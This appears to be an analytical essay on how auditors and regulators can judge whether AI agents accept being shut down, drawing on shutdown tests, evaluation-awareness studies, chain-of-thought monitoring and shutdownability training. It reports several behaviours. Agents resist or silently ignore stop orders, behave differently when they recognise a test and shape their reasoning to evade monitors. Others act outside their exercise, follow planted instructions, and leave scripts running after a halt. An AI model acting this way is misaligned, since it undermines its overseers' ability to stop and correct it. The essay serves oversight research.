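Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 shutdown tests on seven models in *ShutdownMod*, one of the largest sets of such tests so far. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and noted what the model did next. Each agent had a tool for checking whether the request carried a trusted operator's signature.

On one set of command-line tasks with signed requests, Claude Fable 5's rate of non-compliance was 0% over 3,000 tests, which alone would suggest a true rate below about 0.1%. But when the researchers removed the signature system and sent the same requests as plain text, Fable 5 failed to comply in 23% of 300 tests. The first result therefore holds only for agents that can confirm who is giving the order, and a hospital's agent may be unable to do that when a nurse types "stop".

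An agent is sometimes right to ignore an unsigned stop request, because an attacker may have sent it. Biyani and colleagues also planted fake stop requests in files that the agents read while working. Fable 5 stopped for 1 of 32, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. An auditor should ask how often a model obeys real stop requests and how often it obeys fake ones, since a developer could get a perfect compliance score by training its model to stop for anybody.

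A developer who searched only for refusals would have missed most of the failures that occurred without the signature system, because 77% of them were silent, meaning that the agent neither refused nor asked for a delay. Some agents carried on even after confirming the signature, and a few explained that they had work to finish. A model that replies "terminate" has not necessarily ended its process for good, and the tests did not examine whether an agent would try to prevent people from sending the request.

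Evaluation awareness is a harder problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of test samples in which a model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% over one training run. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

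OpenAI tried to check how much this affects its own results. In its simulation on internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also showed awareness of being tested more often, in 9.6% of cases against 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had voiced a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The check is sensible, but it can't exclude cases in which a model recognised the test and didn't mention it.

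Tests built from real work are harder to recognise as tests. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each recording came from a test. Before any stop request appeared, the estimates averaged more than 0.9 for recordings from standard benchmarks and 0.43 for recordings of real developers' sessions. Adding the stop request raised the average for the developers' sessions to 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same two models gave to genuine use in a separate collection. The model under test may still detect signs of a test that these two models missed.

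A single figure for a model's awareness of being tested can also mislead. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that different kinds of awareness affect behaviour differently, and recommends that developers report how often each kind appears. In a shutdown test, a model that believed its skill was being tested might keep working to finish the task, while one that believed its safety was being tested might stop at once.

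More tests may not help if the model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows that such a strategy limits what all the tests combined can reveal. A million clean runs would then show little more than how the model behaves during tests it recognizes.

New situations cause trouble even when a model is unaware that it is being tested. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. These exercises didn't test shutdown, but they show how much a result can depend on a sentence that a customer might leave out.

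Training after a test is another reason for caution, because it can change awareness and other relevant traits. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra, which is normal before a release. An auditor should compare the tested version with the version on sale and ask what training took place in between.

Finally, agents may fail together. If agents resist a stop 0.1% of the time, a company that orders 1,200 of them to stop should expect about one to resist. But OpenAI's agents shared what they learned on a message board in July, and an agent that found a way around a stop could tell hundreds of others. OpenAI has since tested whether agents follow improper instructions found on such a board. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 52% of samples and Astra in none. OpenAI notes that its measurements leave out agents working for the same user in the same software, so they don't cover one of the most common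 ways agents could cooperate.

### Reading the model's reasoning

An auditor might read the model's written reasoning to judge whether it stopped willingly. A plan to block a shutdown in that text is strong evidence of a problem, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that there is no problem.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested whether open-weight models admit when a misleading hint has affected their answer. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had an effect, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. Where the reasoning did acknowledge it, a monitor that read only the answer would have missed 55.4% of cases. The auditor therefore needs the raw reasoning.

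Newer models can also control what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI gave its models instructions about its form or content, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.5 followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, and still answered correctly.

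OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside ordinary text, and when Astra reasoned at length, its reasoning was mostly about as revealing as its predecessor's. Monitoring should therefore still work fairly well on tasks that need a lot of written reasoning, but a model may need hardly any to ignore a stop order.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies training that rewards the wrong thing as one cause of less reliable reasoning. Another is training a model against a monitor of its reasoning, which can teach it to write reasoning that the monitor doesn't catch. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other ways the evidence can fail, such as when a model reasons without text or writes its explanation after choosing the answer. It groups them under five conditions that reasoning must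 meet to be useful, and an auditor could ask the developer for evidence on each.

OpenAI expects that more declines like Astra's would soon make it much less confident in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, goes further and says this monitoring will very likely be unable to do its present job within a year. A law that made clean reasoning a condition of approval could therefore be out of date before its first audit.

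### Looking inside the model

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning. One candidate is interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 open models and found internal signals linked to recognising a test. Researchers could strengthen or weaken these signals by adjusting a model's computations as it ran.

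An auditor could check behavioural tests by weakening the model's internal signal that it is being tested, repeating the stop orders and seeing whether it resists more often. That would be more informative than thousands of extra runs of the original test. But *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* argues that suppressing every kind of awareness at once isn't reliable, because the kinds affect behaviour differently. If the model resisted no more often, the result would also be hard to interpret, since the adjustment might have missed part of the signal. Interpretability can therefore cast doubt on a test result, but it can't yet show that a model has no tendency to resist.

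### Training a model to accept shutdown

A developer may argue that its model will accept being stopped because of how it was trained. The most developed method meant to produce shutdownability is the one Thornley proposed, which trains an agent to have no preference about how long it runs. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describe the reward it uses. The agent plays the same small game many times without remembering earlier rounds, and in each round it earns:

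reward = λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

Here *c* is the value of the coins the agent collected, and *m* is the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The round number is *i*, the number of game lengths on offer is *k*, and *a* is how many times the agent has already chosen this length. The constant λ was 0.9 in the experiments with game-playing agents.

Suppose a game can be short or long, and the agent chose the short game in the first two rounds. In the third round, another short game multiplies its score by 0.9, while a long game multiplies it by about 1.11. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it can't alternate between lengths, so its best policy is to choose a length at random and then play as well as it can.

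In games they had not seen in training, the agents scored about three-quarters of the maximum for both random choice and coin collection. A newer version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies the method to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers offered each model an option that would probably delay its shutdown but lower its score for any given run length. Training reduced the average probability of choosing that option from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama.

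The method produced a real improvement on a kind of question that the training hadn't included. But a 30% chance of giving something up to delay a shutdown is far too high for a company to rely on, and the models chose from written options rather than controlling a computer. Llama also became reluctant to delay its shutdown even when a delay was better in every respect. The method gives no guarantee about other agents that a trained agent might create, although exact copies would share its preferences. If a developer used this method on a large commercial agent, an auditor should treat that as a reason to run the behavioural tests, not as a substitute for them.

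Mathematical proofs about shutdown have a weakness as evidence, since nobody has shown that a deployed model meets their assumptions. Proofs are more useful for the stop mechanism, because the program that ends inference can be small enough for engineers to verify.

### Ranking the evidence

| Evidence, strongest first | What it can establish now | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced drill against a model told to resist | Whether people can halt the copies on the developer's machines, and how fast | Copies elsewhere; harm done before the order |
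| Behavioural tests based on real work | A highest plausible rate of resistance in the situations tested | Other situations; models that recognise the test |
| Written reasoning | That a model planned to resist, if the plan appears | Whether a model with clean reasoning would resist |
| Interpretability | That a test result depended on the model recognising the test | Whether a tendency to resist is absent |
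| Training meant to produce shutdownability | That resistance fell in small models | Whether the method works on a large commercial agent |
| Proofs about the agent's preferences | What would follow if the model met the assumptions | Whether it does |

The top row is well ahead of the rest. The order of the lower rows is less certain and could change quickly, especially if interpretability improves while written reasoning becomes less reliable.

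### A worked file

Imagine a developer that sells an agent to hospitals and files this claim with a regulator: "People can stop our agent at any time, and the agent accepts being stopped." Its file contains the following evidence:

- **Drill.** An assessor told 1,200 agents to defeat the stop and hid 50 more that were not on the developer's list. Staff noticed a planted warning after 22 minutes and gave the order 9 minutes later. The agents' output ended 40 seconds after the order, and staff had revoked all their access within 7 minutes. They found all 50 hidden agents. Three scripts on a rented server ran for another two hours.
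- **Behavioural tests.** The developer gave 3,000 stop orders across 60 scenarios and saw no interference. The model's reasoning mentioned a test in 12% of the runs.
- **Reasoning.** A monitor found no plan to resist.
- **Training and theory.** The developer trained the model on stop orders, and cites a proof that an agent with certain preferences never interferes with its shutdown.

The auditor may conclude that the developer can halt this version of the agent on the developer's own servers, even when the agent tries to prevent it. This would satisfy the ten-minute limit in the model clause. The evidence does not show that a stop would prevent harm. If each of the 1,200 agents took one action a minute, they took about 38,000 actions between the warning and the halt, and the scripts on the rented server kept running after that.

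A developer that finds all 50 agents an assessor has hidden could still be missing up to about 6% of stray copies, or more if real strays are harder to find than the planted ones. The assessor would have to hide about 300, and the developer would have to find them all, to support a figure of 1%.

The behavioural tests show that the agent didn't interfere in any of 3,000 runs across 60 scenarios. If the runs were independent, they would support a resistance rate below 0.1%. If the agent's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, there are effectively only 60 observations, which would be consistent with resistance in up to 5% of scenarios. If hospital staff interrupt the agent 4,000 times a day, the first rate would allow up to 4 cases of resistance a day, and the second would allow up to 200 if each scenario came up equally often.

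The auditor could drop the 360 runs in which the model mentioned a test, but this would barely change the first figure. The model may also have recognised other tests without mentioning them, and the clean reasoning doesn't settle whether it did. The training record gives some reason to expect good behaviour. The proof adds nothing until the developer shows that its model has the preferences the proof assumes.

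The auditor should therefore accept the first half of the claim for this version and for the developer's own servers, and ask for a way to end scripts on rented servers. The developer should leave the second half out of anything it shows to hospitals. It could instead say that the agent stopped in 3,000 tests covering 60 situations, and that staff can cut it off within a minute of an order if it refuses.
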